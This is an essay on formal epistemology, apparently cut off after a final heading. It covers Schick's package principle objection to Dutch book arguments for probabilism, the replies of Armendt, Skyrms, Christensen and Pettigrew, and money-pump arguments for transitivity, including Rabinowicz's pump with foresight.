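# The package principle objection to Dutch book and coherence arguments

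## The Dutch book argument and Schick's objection to it

A Dutch book argument uses bets to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must follow certain rules. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules would find each bet in a certain set acceptable, even though the bets together lose money whatever happens. The best-known version is still the most famous argument for the Bayesian thesis that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937.

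The package principle objection concerns the step from accepting each bet to accepting all of them together. Frederic Schick argued in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) that a person may be ready to take each of several bets on its own and yet refuse to take them all, because holding some changes what the others are worth. If Schick is right, a person can break the laws of probability and still have no reason to accept the set of bets that guarantees a loss.

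### Credences and betting prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. The basic version has three laws. No credence is below 0. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. This last law, finite additivity, matters most here.

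Credences are hard to observe, so the argument uses betting prices. A person's betting price for a bet is the price at which he is equally willing to buy or sell it. The philosopher Alan Hájek writes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that someone with credence p in a proposition values at p times S a bet that pays S if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. This link between credence and price is based on expected utility, the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If someone cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and has a credence of 0.4 in a proposition, then a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true is worth 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $0, or 40 cents, to him. At that price the bet has an expected gain of zero, so he is willing to take either side.

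Weighting the losing outcome by 0.6 assumes that the credences in a proposition and in its denial sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this observation to Hedden (2013) and adds that the link between credences and fair prices therefore presupposes much of what probabilists want to prove.

### A book against credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6

Let h and k be two propositions that cannot both be true, such as that the grey horse wins a race and that the black horse wins it. Suppose a person has credence 0.4 in h, 0.4 in k, and 0.6 in "h or k". By the addition rule, their credence in "h or k" should be 0.8.

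A bookie now offers three deals at the person's own prices. The person buys a $1 bet on h for $0.40, buys a $1 bet on k for $0.40, and sells the bookie a $1 bet on "h or k" for $0.60. That is $0.80 out and $0.60 in, so the person is 20 cents down before the race. The race does not bring the money back:

| Outcome | Bet on h (bought) | Bet on k (bought) | Bet on "h or k" (sold) | Balance of prices | Net result |
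|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h true, k false | +$1.00 | $0 | −$1.00 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| k true, h false | $0 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| both false | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

These three deals are a Dutch book because each is acceptable at the person's own prices, but together they lose the person money in every case. If the credence in "h or k" had been too high, say 0.9, the bookie would have reversed every deal and the person would have lost 10 cents. Only a credence of 0.8 avoids a sure loss, and at any other credence the bookie can make the loss as large as they like by raising the stakes.

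### Where the argument adds up values

Hájek lays the argument out in four premises, which in slightly different words are these:

- P1. A person's credences match that person's betting prices.
- P2. Whenever betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices forms a Dutch book. (This is the Dutch Book theorem.)
- P3. If such a book exists, the person is open to losing money to a bookie, come what may.
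- P4. Anyone open to losses of that kind is irrational.

The conclusion is that a person whose credences break the laws of probability is irrational. Hájek separates this from the stronger conclusion that such a person is irrational as a believer and not merely imprudent with money. Most probabilists want the stronger conclusion. He also insists on the converse theorem, proved independently by John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman in 1955, that prices that obey the laws admit no Dutch book. Without it, everyone might be exposed to sure losses, in which case the exposure would be no reason to prefer one set of credences to another.

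Nobody in this dispute questions P2, which is mathematics. The table above validly adds dollar amounts, but P3 also requires an assumption about the person. To get from "there are three deals, each acceptable at these prices" to "this person can lose 20 cents for sure", we must assume that someone who would accept each deal alone would also accept all three together. Hájek therefore locates the package principle in P3. The 2013 blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states it as a separate premise, that a person who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the two as a book.

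In its stronger form, the package principle is the assumption that the value of a set of bets to a person is the sum of the values of the individual bets. The weaker form is only that bets acceptable individually are acceptable together. The Dutch book against 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 needs only the weaker form, because the bookie just needs the person to accept the whole set.

The difference between the two claims nearly disappears, though, for anyone who buys and sells at the same price. Suppose the prices of two bets are a and b. Buying each bet at its price is acceptable, so by the weaker claim buying both for a + b is acceptable, and the pair must be worth at least a + b. Selling each is also acceptable, so selling both for a + b is too, and the pair can be worth no more than that. The pair is therefore worth exactly a + b, as full additivity requires, so a defender gains little by retreating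 to the weaker claim.

Some Dutch books rely on neither version, because they consist of a single bet. A person with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1, losing 10 cents. A person with a negative credence will pay someone to take away a bet that can only bring in money. A person with a credence above 1 will pay more than $1 for a bet that returns at most $1. Armendt (1993) explains in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that the person in the tautology case values a bet that is certain to pay $1 differently from a gift of $1, though the two are equivalent.

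Even if Schick's objection succeeds, it does not affect probabilism's requirements that credences lie between 0 and 1 and that tautologies have credence 1. The objection applies to the addition rule, because the Dutch book argument for that rule needs a package of bets. Even showing that credence in rain and credence in no rain must sum to 1 requires a bet on each.

### Schick's argument

Schick was not the first to notice the gap. Armendt finds the objection in a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg, "Subjective Probability: Criticisms, Reflections, and Problems", and Hájek names Patrick Maher (1993) alongside Schick as a critic of the principle. Schick's paper uses the term "value additivity", not "package principle". By December 2007 the latter was familiar enough for Armendt (2007) to use it as a gloss on the assumption of additive values in *Stake-Invariant Belief*. Schwarz uses the phrase "package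 principle objection" in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018). Schick contributed a compact way to see what the assumption amounts to.

Suppose a person already holds bet B and a bookie offers bet A. What is A worth now? It is worth whatever it adds. Schick writes this incremental value as v(A/B) and defines it by subtraction:

v(A/B) = v(A and B) − v(B)

The values of the two bets are independent if A is worth the same whether or not the person holds B, that is, if v(A/B) = v(A). Since v(A/B) is defined as v(A and B) − v(B), this holds exactly when v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B), which is additivity. Value additivity and value independence are therefore the same assumption. The independence form makes it clearer that this is an assumption about a person's preferences rather than arithmetic, because it requires that no bet in the set ever makes another more or less worth having.

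The person with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 need not be like that. A $1 bet on h and a $1 bet on k together pay the same amount in the same circumstances as a $1 bet on "h or k", so someone who prices equivalent bets equally will price the pair at $0.60. For a person who already holds the bet on k, adding the bet on h is therefore worth $0.60 − $0.40, or 20 cents. If the bookie offers the three deals as a set, the person can see that the set is worth minus 20 cents and turn it down. If the bookie starts with the bet on k, the person buys it for 40 cents and then declines to pay another 40 for the bet on h. Schwarz likewise observes that an agent who cares about the net outcome of all the transactions, and not just the one currently on offer, has no obvious reason to make all three.

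Armendt sets out the gap in a line that is useful to have in view:

V(bet on h) + V(bet on k) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "h or k")

The right-hand equality is secure, because denying it means giving two prices to the same thing, and Ramsey had called it absurd for a choice to depend on the form in which someone offers the options. The left-hand equality is the package principle. Consistency does not require it, as Armendt concedes, although he ultimately defends the Dutch book argument. The person in the example satisfies the right-hand equality but violates the left-hand one.

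Schick concludes that when someone's prices for single bets fail to add up, either their credences are improper, meaning that they break the laws of probability, or the values of the bets are not independent. The person faces a sure loss only if they have both improper credences and independent values, so they can escape it by giving up either one. A further argument is needed to show that the credences are at fault.

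A defender might answer that the argument does not need full additivity, only the assumption that bets acceptable one at a time are acceptable together. Schick does not accept this weaker assumption either, and the subtraction formula shows why it is as doubtful as additivity. The value of the pair is v(A/B) + v(B), so both bets can be worth taking alone while v(A/B) is so far below zero that the pair is not worth taking.

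A subtler reply is that although this person's values may not be independent, they could be, and the improper credences would then lead to ruin, so the credences are dangerous even if they do no harm now. Schick responds in a footnote that the same reasoning counts against independent values, since a person who has them might have improper credences. I see no way to break this symmetry as long as the sure loss is the only evidence, so a defender has to find a separate reason why values for bets ought to add up.

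### Bets that change one another's value

Schick's objection is more than a technicality because sensible people do not always value bets independently. Some exceptions weaken the Dutch book argument more than others.

Armendt describes a person with $2 in his pocket. The bus home costs $1, and a cab, which he would much prefer, costs $6. Someone offers him a bet on a fair die in which he risks $1 to win $6 if it lands on six. He is happy to take it, because if he loses he still has the bus fare. He would take the same bet on a five for the same reason. But he will not take both, because although that would double his chance of the cab from one in six to one in three, he would have to walk home in the other two cases out of three. Each bet is acceptable alone but the two are not acceptable together, so even the weaker form of the principle fails. Yet there is nothing wrong with his credences,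 which are 1/6 for the five, 1/6 for the six, and 1/3 for one or the other. Anyone who inferred his credences from his willingness to bet would wrongly find an error in them. The natural reply is that dollars are a poor measure of what he cares about, and that the payoffs should be in utility.

In Hájek's example, by contrast, two bets are worth much more together than the sum of their separate values, because neither prize alone would buy a bus ticket but the two together would. This violates full additivity. A buyer who likes each bet will like the pair even more, so the buyer still satisfies the weaker claim. The seller violates it by being willing to sell either bet cheaply but not both for the sum of those prices.

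The ticket example has limited bearing on the book against h and k. Since h and k exclude each other, the two bets never both pay, so there are no prizes to pool. Armendt points out that the losses, however, can add up for someone who buys both bets. He finds it rather hard to think of examples in which a set of bets on exclusive propositions is worth more than the sum of its members. He offers one, a person who overpays for a broad insurance policy compared with what he would pay for each of two narrower policies that do not overlap.

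In another of Hájek's cases, he is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics. If he bets on Labour, he becomes less confident about her mood, so a bet on her mood is worth less to him. In Schick's notation, v(A/B) is below v(A). Paying the winnings in utility instead of money would not remove this effect. Schwarz gives a purer example: a person who has already staked a great deal on her buying no more bets today may well refuse to buy any bet, however good the price.

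Hájek argues that a defender cannot set such cases aside by counting as Dutch books only sets of bets that do not interfere with one another. First, the Dutch Book theorem would become false, because a person's only violations of the probability laws might concern propositions on which bets do interfere, and then no book of the permitted kind would exist. Second, the probabilist's thesis is that any violation is irrational, so a conclusion limited to propositions on which bets do not interfere would not be enough. The correlated bet seems to me a more stubborn difficulty than the bus fare because a better choice of currency does not remove it.

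The package principle is weakest when the package is infinite. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple without penalty, and if she takes infinitely many others, she has lost the Garden anyway and still gets more apple. Yet if she takes every piece, she must leave. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she has to settle on all the pieces at once, rationality does not require her to take each piece merely because taking it is better than leaving it.

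They give a betting version, which they credit to McGee (1999). A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails. Bet 1 wins $3 if tails first comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes. Bet 2 loses $4 if tails first comes on toss 1, and wins $9 if it first comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if tails first comes on toss 2, and wins $21 if it first comes on toss 3. The series continues, with each bet's loss a dollar more than the previous bet's gain. Every bet has a positive expected value; for bet 2 it is −$4 × 1/2 + $9 × 1/4, or 25 cents. But someone who takes them all is certain to lose a dollar. This bettor's credences match the chances of a fair coin, and every dollar is worth the same to him, so neither improper credences nor an odd attitude to money explains the loss.

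Arntzenius and colleagues infer that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases. This undercuts the Dutch book argument for countable additivity, the extension of the addition rule to infinitely many exclusive propositions, because that argument needs an infinite set of bets. It does not affect the argument that uses only the three bets on h, k and "h or k". They show that with finitely many options, the best overall choice includes any option that is better to take whatever else one takes. That condition is strong, though, and the bet on a five does not meet it for the man with the bus fare, because it is worth taking only if he has not already taken the bet on a six.

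## Must a rational agent's values for bets add up?

Given Schick's objection, a defender of the Dutch book argument needs a reason, other than the sure loss itself, why the values of bets should add up. One place to start is the man with the bus fare, who refuses the second bet because losing $2 would hurt him more than twice as much as losing $1. His refusal reflects his finances, not his beliefs, and a bookie could avoid the problem by keeping the stakes too low to matter.

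### Small stakes

Under ordinary risk aversion, the values of bets nearly add up when the stakes are small. Suppose someone has $1,000 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, so that each further dollar is worth a little less to him. If he takes an even-odds bet of $10 on a fair coin, his position is worth as much to him as a certain √(1,010 × 990), or about $999.95, so the risk costs him about 5 cents. Two such bets on the same toss amount to one bet of $20. Since √(1,020 × 980) is about $999.80, the pair costs him about 20 cents, which is 10 cents more than the total for the two bets valued singly. With $1 bets, this gap is about a tenth of a cent.

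The gap is generally about the square of the stake, divided by the bettor's wealth, so it shrinks faster than the sure loss from a Dutch book, which is proportional to the stake. With credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the bettor loses $2 at $10 stakes and 20 cents at $1 stakes. At $1 stakes, the loss is 200 times the gap.

Risk aversion is an even weaker defense when the bets are on h and k, because it should make the pair worth more than the two bets priced separately, not less. Only one of the bets can win, so each partly insures against losing the other. Someone with $1,000, logarithmic utility and coherent credences of 0.4 in h, 0.4 in k and 0.8 in "h or k" would pay about 1.6 cents more for two $10 bets as a pair than for the two separately. The bettor with a credence of 0.6 in "h or k" would pay $2 less for the pair than for the two separately.

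Stakes cannot shrink indefinitely, because of what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles", a remark Susan Vineberg cites in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these arguments. If each bet is a nuisance worth 5 cents to the bettor, the bookie has to improve all three prices by that much. This uses up 15 of his 20 cents at $1 stakes, and at 50-cent stakes he loses money. At $10 stakes the 15 cents hardly matters. Some range of stakes is therefore workable, though Vineberg objects that every such limit narrows the situations in which anyone can inflict the loss.

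Schick can grant all of this. The bettor's refusal of the three deals has nothing to do with risk, since together they guarantee a loss. Low stakes rule out one explanation of why his prices fail to add up, but they give him no reason to make them add up.

### Bets that pay in utility

A more thorough repair measures payoffs in utility instead of dollars. Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), grants that one bet that pays both a sow and a boar may be worth more than two separate bets that pay one animal each. He compares this to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which yields less than two quarts of fluid but doesn't refute arithmetic. He thinks the relevant combination is the "mathematical aggregate" of the two bets, whose payoff in each case has the same utility as the two bets' separate payoffs added together.

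Maher pointed out that such a bet can't be paid in dollar amounts fixed by what the dollars were worth to the bettor beforehand, because winning one bet changes what the next dollars are worth. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, answers that a bet on 2 units of utility should pay goods worth 2 units at the time of payment. He adds that the rules might have to forbid paying two bets at exactly the same moment. This proposal deals with the bus fare and bus ticket cases.

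Skyrms then derives additivity from two assumptions:

- A bet that pays the same utility whatever happens is worth that utility.
- Swapping one bet in an aggregate for another of equal value does not change the value of the aggregate.

If two bets are each worth 0.4 to an agent, swapping each for a sure 0.4 leaves the agent with a sure 0.8, so the original pair must also have been worth 0.8.

The person with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 will not agree that swapping the bet on k for a sure 0.4 leaves the total value unchanged. He values the bet on h and a sure 0.4 together at 0.8, but the bets on h and k together at 0.6. Skyrms finds it hard to see how anyone could object, since utilities can only combine by addition. But someone can object without thinking that the payoffs interact.

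Pruss (2019) distinguishes two ways to value a set of bets. The direct way is to multiply each payoff by the credence in the event that triggers it, and add the results. For the bets on h and k, this gives 0.4 × $1 + 0.4 × $1, or 80 cents. The indirect way is to work out what the whole set pays in each case, and then weight each possible total by the credence that the set will pay that total. This gives 0.6 × $1, or 60 cents. The two methods agree if and only if the bettor's credences obey the addition rule, and the usual Dutch Book theorem relies on the direct one. Telling this bettor that expected utilities add therefore assumes the addition rule, which his credences violate.

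Skyrms has an argument for critics who doubt the swap, and it doesn't add the values of two bets. Suppose someone is indifferent between a bet on p and a bet on not-p, each paying 1 unit of utility and each worth x to him. A fair coin decides which he gets, with heads giving him the bet on p and tails the bet on not-p. He gets something worth x whichever way the coin lands, so the gamble is worth x. He wins on heads if p is true and on tails if p is false, so either way he has a half chance of 1 unit. The gamble is therefore worth 0.5, and x must be 0.5.

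Each step of this argument replaces a part of the gamble with what that part would be worth alone. The argument therefore still assumes value independence, though in a weaker and more plausible form, even though it involves no package of bets. Someone who values each bet at 0.4 could value the coin-tossed gamble at 0.5 and deny that the parts keep their separate values inside it.

Utilities are usually derived from a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The same proof supplies credences that obey the laws of probability. Hájek warns that this could make the Dutch book argument superfluous, because anyone entitled to the utilities already has an argument for probabilism.

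Maher welcomes that result and would drop the Dutch book argument. In *Betting on Theories* (1993) he calls probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On his view, if all of a person's preferences maximize expected utility for some credences and utilities, attributing those credences and utilities to the person is a perfect interpretation. His own argument involves no bookie or set of bets, so interference between bets does not affect it.

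Vineberg cites Maher for the further objection that a commitment to a sure loss need not be irrational, even if bets with payoffs in utility show that incoherent credences commit a person to one. As Hájek notes, losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. In a dispute over bets made at different times, Maher counts only the choice of a dominated option as irrational, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative however things turn out.

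The representation theorem does not avoid Schick's objection, however. Armendt observes that theorists choose their axioms partly to derive expected utility, and he quotes Richard Jeffrey, who admitted of one of his own, "The axiom is there because we need it". A critic who doubts that values add up can also doubt Jeffrey's axiom, or Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two options depends only on the cases in which they differ.

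Christensen objects to the step from preferences to beliefs. Credences also explain why someone fears a possible intruder, or why a patient improves on a placebo, so the interpretation that best fits a person's preferences may not best fit the person as a whole. He also reports Lyle Zynda's result that an incoherent set of credences, combined with a non-standard way of valuing options, can fit the same preferences equally well. Maher's argument avoids the package principle, but it relies on assumptions that are at least as open to dispute.

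### Two prices for one bet

On another reading, the agent's real fault is inconsistency, not exposure to a sure loss. Ramsey first said that it would be absurd for a choice to depend on the form in which the options are offered, and only afterwards mentioned the "cunning better". Skyrms takes the bookie to be a dramatic device and the loss to be a symptom. Armendt calls the underlying fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding values at the same time. The bookie merely sells at the higher value and buys back at the lower. On this reading, pointing out that cunning bookies are rare or that one can always decline to bet does not answer the argument.

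The charge of inconsistency does not establish the addition rule, because consistency does not require the left-hand equality in Armendt's chain, between the summed values of the single bets and the value of the pair. The bettor with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 can therefore break the rule without giving one thing two prices. Hájek reports that those who reject the package principle deny that this involves any double-think.

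Skyrms supports the equality on the left with an example. A bookie who sells one betting contract for an ounce of gold and another for two ounces has, in effect, sold the pair for three. This is true of Skyrms's bookie because Skyrms stipulates that he trades any quantity at his posted prices. Someone who has made no such promise sells the pair for three ounces only if he completes both sales.

Armendt's defence of the equality on the left is more careful. Bayesians already assume that a credence does not vary with the stakes. A person should be equally confident that there will be a storm tomorrow whether he could lose a boat or would only have to carry an umbrella, even if he acts more cautiously about the boat. Suppose someone would risk $1 to win $6 on rolling a five. If his odds hold at every stake, he should also risk $2 to win $12, which is the same as taking the $1 bet twice. Fixed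 odds therefore amount to additivity for bets on one proposition.

Armendt then asks why anyone would reject additivity for bets on different propositions. The natural reason is that losses matter more when they accumulate, but they accumulate just as much when the stake on a single proposition doubles. A critic who gives this reason should therefore have objected earlier, to the assumption that odds stay fixed as the stake changes, and so to the whole Bayesian idea of a degree of belief.

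This works against critics who appeal to risk, but fixed odds do not entail the addition rule. A bettor can hold to 40 cents in the dollar on h, 40 on k and 60 on "h or k" at any stake. He prices the pair of bets on h and k at 60 simply because his credence in "h or k" is 0.6.

Armendt also admits that his defence covers only sets of bets valued at less than the sum of their parts. Someone with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 values the pair above the sum. Compounded losses give no reason to do that, so asking for fixed odds does not remove whatever reason the person has. Armendt argues instead that plausible cases of this kind are rare, and that the argument is an illustration resting on assumptions that often hold, not a proof without assumptions. That is a fair account of what the argument can do, but probabilism condemns every violation of the addition rule, including the rare ones.

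Even when nobody disputes additivity, Vineberg doubts that incoherence always involves conflicting evaluations. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain that the theorem is true without giving any one thing two different values.

### Agents who want only money

Christensen tries to remove interference by choosing the bettor. His "simple agent" values money, values every dollar equally and values nothing else. If such an agent has credence 2/3 in a proposition, those beliefs justify treating as fair a bet that wins $1 if it is true and loses $2 if it is false. Christensen then argues in three steps:

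- A set of odds offered together is defective if it allows bets that are bound to leave the agent with less money.
- If a simple agent's beliefs justify each of the odds in a defective set, the beliefs are defective.
- The defect lies in the beliefs and not in the simple tastes, so anyone else with the same beliefs has it too.

The package principle would enter at the second step. Christensen concedes that it fails for people in general, because a second roast duck is worth less to someone who already has one. He argues that for a simple agent, the millionth dollar is worth as much as the first, so bets that are fair individually should be fair together. Maher had asked whether, without assuming the addition rule, one can fault the beliefs of an agent who has credence 1/3 in a proposition and 1/3 in its denial. Christensen answers that even people with no view about the addition rule would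 find it plausible that beliefs should fit together somehow.

Valuing every dollar equally is not quite enough to make an agent's values for bets add up, though. The indirect calculation that gave 60 cents for the bets on h and k already treated every dollar as equal, so a simple agent who uses it prices the pair below the sum of its parts. Christensen has excluded interference between prizes, but the bettor's refusal of the package didn't depend on it.

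Vineberg objects to generalizing from simple agents to all agents. She argues that beliefs justify a bet only in combination with preferences, so the example shows a defect in the combination, and the same beliefs might be harmless alongside other preferences. She adds that incoherence could even benefit a simple agent if the local bookies always offered the book in reverse, guaranteeing him a gain.

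Schwarz instead imagines a bettor who has the same credences but cares only about what the present transaction will bring. She makes all three deals and loses 20 cents. Schwarz argues that her beliefs must be at fault, since her desires and her way of choosing are not. He acknowledges a weak premise, that her choices are irrational because they add up to a loss, even though she does not care what they add up to. If she did care, the package problem would return, and Schwarz has no answer to it for the addition rule.

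### A single choice instead of a book

The most promising reply does not rely on sets of bets. It grew out of Brian Hedden's (2013) objection to the way the Dutch book argument sets prices. Hedden holds that people should choose by expected utility even when their credences are incoherent, and that this can conflict with buying and selling at one's credence. Pettigrew's *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) illustrates the conflict with a man who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Someone offers him £65 for a bet on which he must pay out £100 if it rains. Under the standard rule he should sell, because £65 is more than the £60 at which his credence prices the bet. But the expected utility of selling is 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65, or −8, so he should refuse. Hedden gives an example of incoherent credences that no bookie can exploit with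 a Dutch book if the person chooses by expected utility.

One of Pettigrew's answers is to allow both rules, which at least permits an incoherent bettor to accept a Dutch book. But this still involves judging the deals one by one and then adding up the results, so Schick's objection applies equally.

His other answer changes the target. A Dutch book is bad because the bettor would do better in every case by refusing it, which makes accepting it a dominated option, and incoherent credences can favour a dominated option in a single choice. In a blog post of the same title, Pettigrew takes Hedden's credences over three possible worlds: 0.7 in w1, 0 in "w2 or w3", 0.8 in "w1 or w2", and 0 in w3. The two options have these utilities:

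| Option | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

A is better than B in every world. A's utility depends only on whether w1 is the actual world, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77, or 54.6. B's utility depends only on whether w3 is the actual world, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75, or 59.2. Someone who maximizes expected utility, calculated this way, therefore chooses B.

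Pettigrew proves that credences always give a dominating option the higher expected utility exactly when they meet three conditions: credence 0 in contradictions, some positive credence M in tautologies, and the addition rule. Such credences are ordinary probabilities multiplied by M, which multiplies every expected utility by M and leaves their order unchanged. If credences break the conditions, two ways of dividing up the possibilities give different total credences. Pettigrew builds the better option on the division with the smaller total and the worse option on the division with the larger one.

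The theorem does not determine whether M is 1. Pettigrew settles this with the single-bet book against a credence below 1 in a tautology, so the argument never requires the values of bets to add up.

His construction also works against the familiar bettor. Suppose the bettor's credence that neither horse wins is 0.4. Option A pays $10.30 if "h or k" is true and $10.20 if neither is. Option B pays $10.00 on h, $9.90 on k and $9.80 on neither. A's expected value is 0.6 × $10.30 + 0.4 × $10.20, or $10.26. B's is 0.4 × ($10.00 + $9.90 + $9.80), or $11.88. The bettor refused the Dutch book because his own value for the set was negative. He can see that B is worse and refuse it too, but only by overruling his own expected values, and then he gives up the rule that was supposed to connect his credences with his choices. The example also meets Maher's standard, since B is a dominated option and not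 merely a sure loss.

Expected utility still adds up contributions from separate outcomes, and someone who weighs risk differently may reject that sum too. Even a bettor who accepts it can avoid the wrong verdict by comparing both options over the same list of outcomes. Over h, k and neither, A comes to 0.4 × ($10.30 + $10.30 + $10.20), or $12.32, which is more than B's $11.88. He went wrong by valuing A over two outcomes and B over three.

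The bettor then needs a reason to use one list of outcomes rather than another. Pettigrew gives a further example in which the list determines which bet has the higher expected utility. A man must buy either a bet on rain or a bet against it. If he considers only whether it rains, one bet has an expected utility of 2 and the other 0. If he also distinguishes windy days from calm ones, these values are reversed. Pettigrew concludes that either choice is permissible, while Hedden concludes that the man's credences are irrational. Hedden's conclusion is better if the value of an option should not depend on how finely someone lists its outcomes. That requirement is close to Ramsey's remark about the form in which options are presented, and the bettor can violate it even when considering a single bet.

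## Money pumps and trades offered one after another

Representation theorems start from axioms about preference. One of these axioms, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. The usual argument for transitivity uses a money pump, a sequence of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that together leave them with a sure loss.

In Schick's version, a man holds A. He prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and he will pay $1 for each improvement. A trader offers him B for A, then C for B, then A for C. After three trades the man holds A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can begin another round.

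Someone could have such preferences for ordinary reasons. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, but prefers less sugar whenever the taste is the same. If A is the cup with one lump, B the cup with three and C the cup with two, these preferences form Schick's cycle. Gustafsson still thinks the cycle is irrational, and also uses money pumps to defend other axioms, including Independence, which says that a preference between two prospects does not change when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a similar argument about future AI systems.

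### Additivity over time

Schick argues that the money pump relies on the same assumption as the Dutch book, applied to trades made at different times. Suppose the man would pay up to $2 for each swap, and the price is $1. Each trade is worth $1 to him when he considers it alone, so the three values add up to a gain of $3. Together, however, the trades cost him $3 and change nothing else. We can expect him to make all three only if we assume that each trade keeps its separate value whatever trades came before it.

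Schick's remedy is for the man to look back, notice where the trades are taking him, and set zero value on the next one, so that he no longer has a reason to pay for it. Schick calls a set of dispositions exploitable if a trader could lead someone who acted on them to a sure loss, and he denies that exploitability by itself reveals a fault. The man loses money only if his preferences are cyclic and he also keeps treating each offer as though it had no history.

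How much the remedy helps depends on when the agent looks back at his earlier trades. If he waits until he has completed the cycle, he avoids ruin but has already lost $3. Gustafsson cites Schick himself for the point that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

By his own preferences, refusing the third trade leaves the man worse off than completing the round. If he refuses, he has C and is $2 poorer. Since he would pay up to $2 to exchange C for A, he would rather have A and be $3 poorer.

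The subtraction formula that Schick used for bets shows that the man starts to lose with the second trade. Measured against A, which he held at first, the first trade is worth $1. The first two together are worth minus $4, because they leave him with C and cost him $2. All three are worth minus $3. The second trade therefore lowers the total by $5, and the third raises it by $1. He prefers having B at a cost of $1 to having A, so he should make the first trade and then stop.

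Yet when the second offer comes, he holds B and can trade it for C, which he prefers even at the extra cost. If he refuses because of what he used to hold, he keeps the one he likes less, and his choice depends on his past trades.

### Choices that ignore the past

Gustafsson calls the principle that rules this out decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices someone may face and where each leads. Under separability, whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on the parts of the tree that the person can still reach from there.

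Two men have the same preferences and the same amount of money. Each holds C and can swap it for A by paying $1. One received C as a gift, while the other began with A and reached C through two trades. If they care only about what they end up with, they face the same possible outcomes. Schick's look-back remedy lets the second man refuse an offer that the first should accept, so it violates separability.

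A man who looks ahead can refuse the second trade without breaking it. Holding B, he foresees that if he takes C he will later pay to get A. So he is choosing between B at a total cost of $1 and A at a total cost of $3, and he prefers B. This is backward induction, which means predicting one's last choice and using that prediction to make the choice before it. The same reasoning leads him to accept the first trade and stop there, so foresight defeats the standard pump. Sobel's *Money Pumps* reaches the same result for a man called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel thinks can be reasonable.

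### A pump that works despite foresight

Foresight doesn't protect the man if the trader is persistent. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has the trader repeat any offer that the man refuses, up to three offers in all. The man will accept whatever offer comes last. Because he knows this, he prefers to accept the second offer, and because he knows he will accept the second, he prefers to accept the first. He makes all three trades and loses $3, even though he foresees the loss.

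The reasoning has a weak point, since it requires the man to predict sensible choices even at stages that he could reach only by making a foolish one. Someone who has just made a mistake may have good reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by putting the payment first. The man starts with A and knows the whole schedule of offers. Accepting any offer ends the dealings:

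| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 to keep A | A, $1 poorer | He will take C at the second offer | Accept |
| Second: swap A for C | C | He will take B at the third offer | Accept |
| Third: swap A for B | B | A | Accept |

He pays $1 for something he already has, because he prefers A at that price to the C he would otherwise end up with.

The argument assumes only that he stays rational, and trusts himself to do so, at stages he can reach without an irrational choice. If refusing the first offer were rational, he would reach the second still trusting himself to choose rationally. If refusing the second were rational too, he would expect to take B at the third. But he prefers C to B, so refusing the second offer is irrational and he would take C. Since he prefers A, even at a cost of $1, to C, refusing the first offer is also irrational.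 If his preferences also hold when prices differ by a cent, a longer series of offers makes him pay more than $1 million at the start.

This pump does not depend on the package principle. The man makes one trade, and at every step he compares two final holdings, so he never adds the value of one trade to the value of another. Schick's remedy does not help him, because he has no earlier trades to look back on when he gets the first offer.

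The pump does need separability, which resembles value independence but is less demanding. Separability requires only that a person's choices not depend on possibilities he can no longer reach. The man with the bus fare can obey it and still refuse a second bet, because the first bet has put one of his dollars at risk and so changed what can still happen to him. A critic of the package principle can therefore accept separability. A critic who wants to defend cyclic preferences against this pump needs a further reason to reject separability.

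### Keeping to a plan

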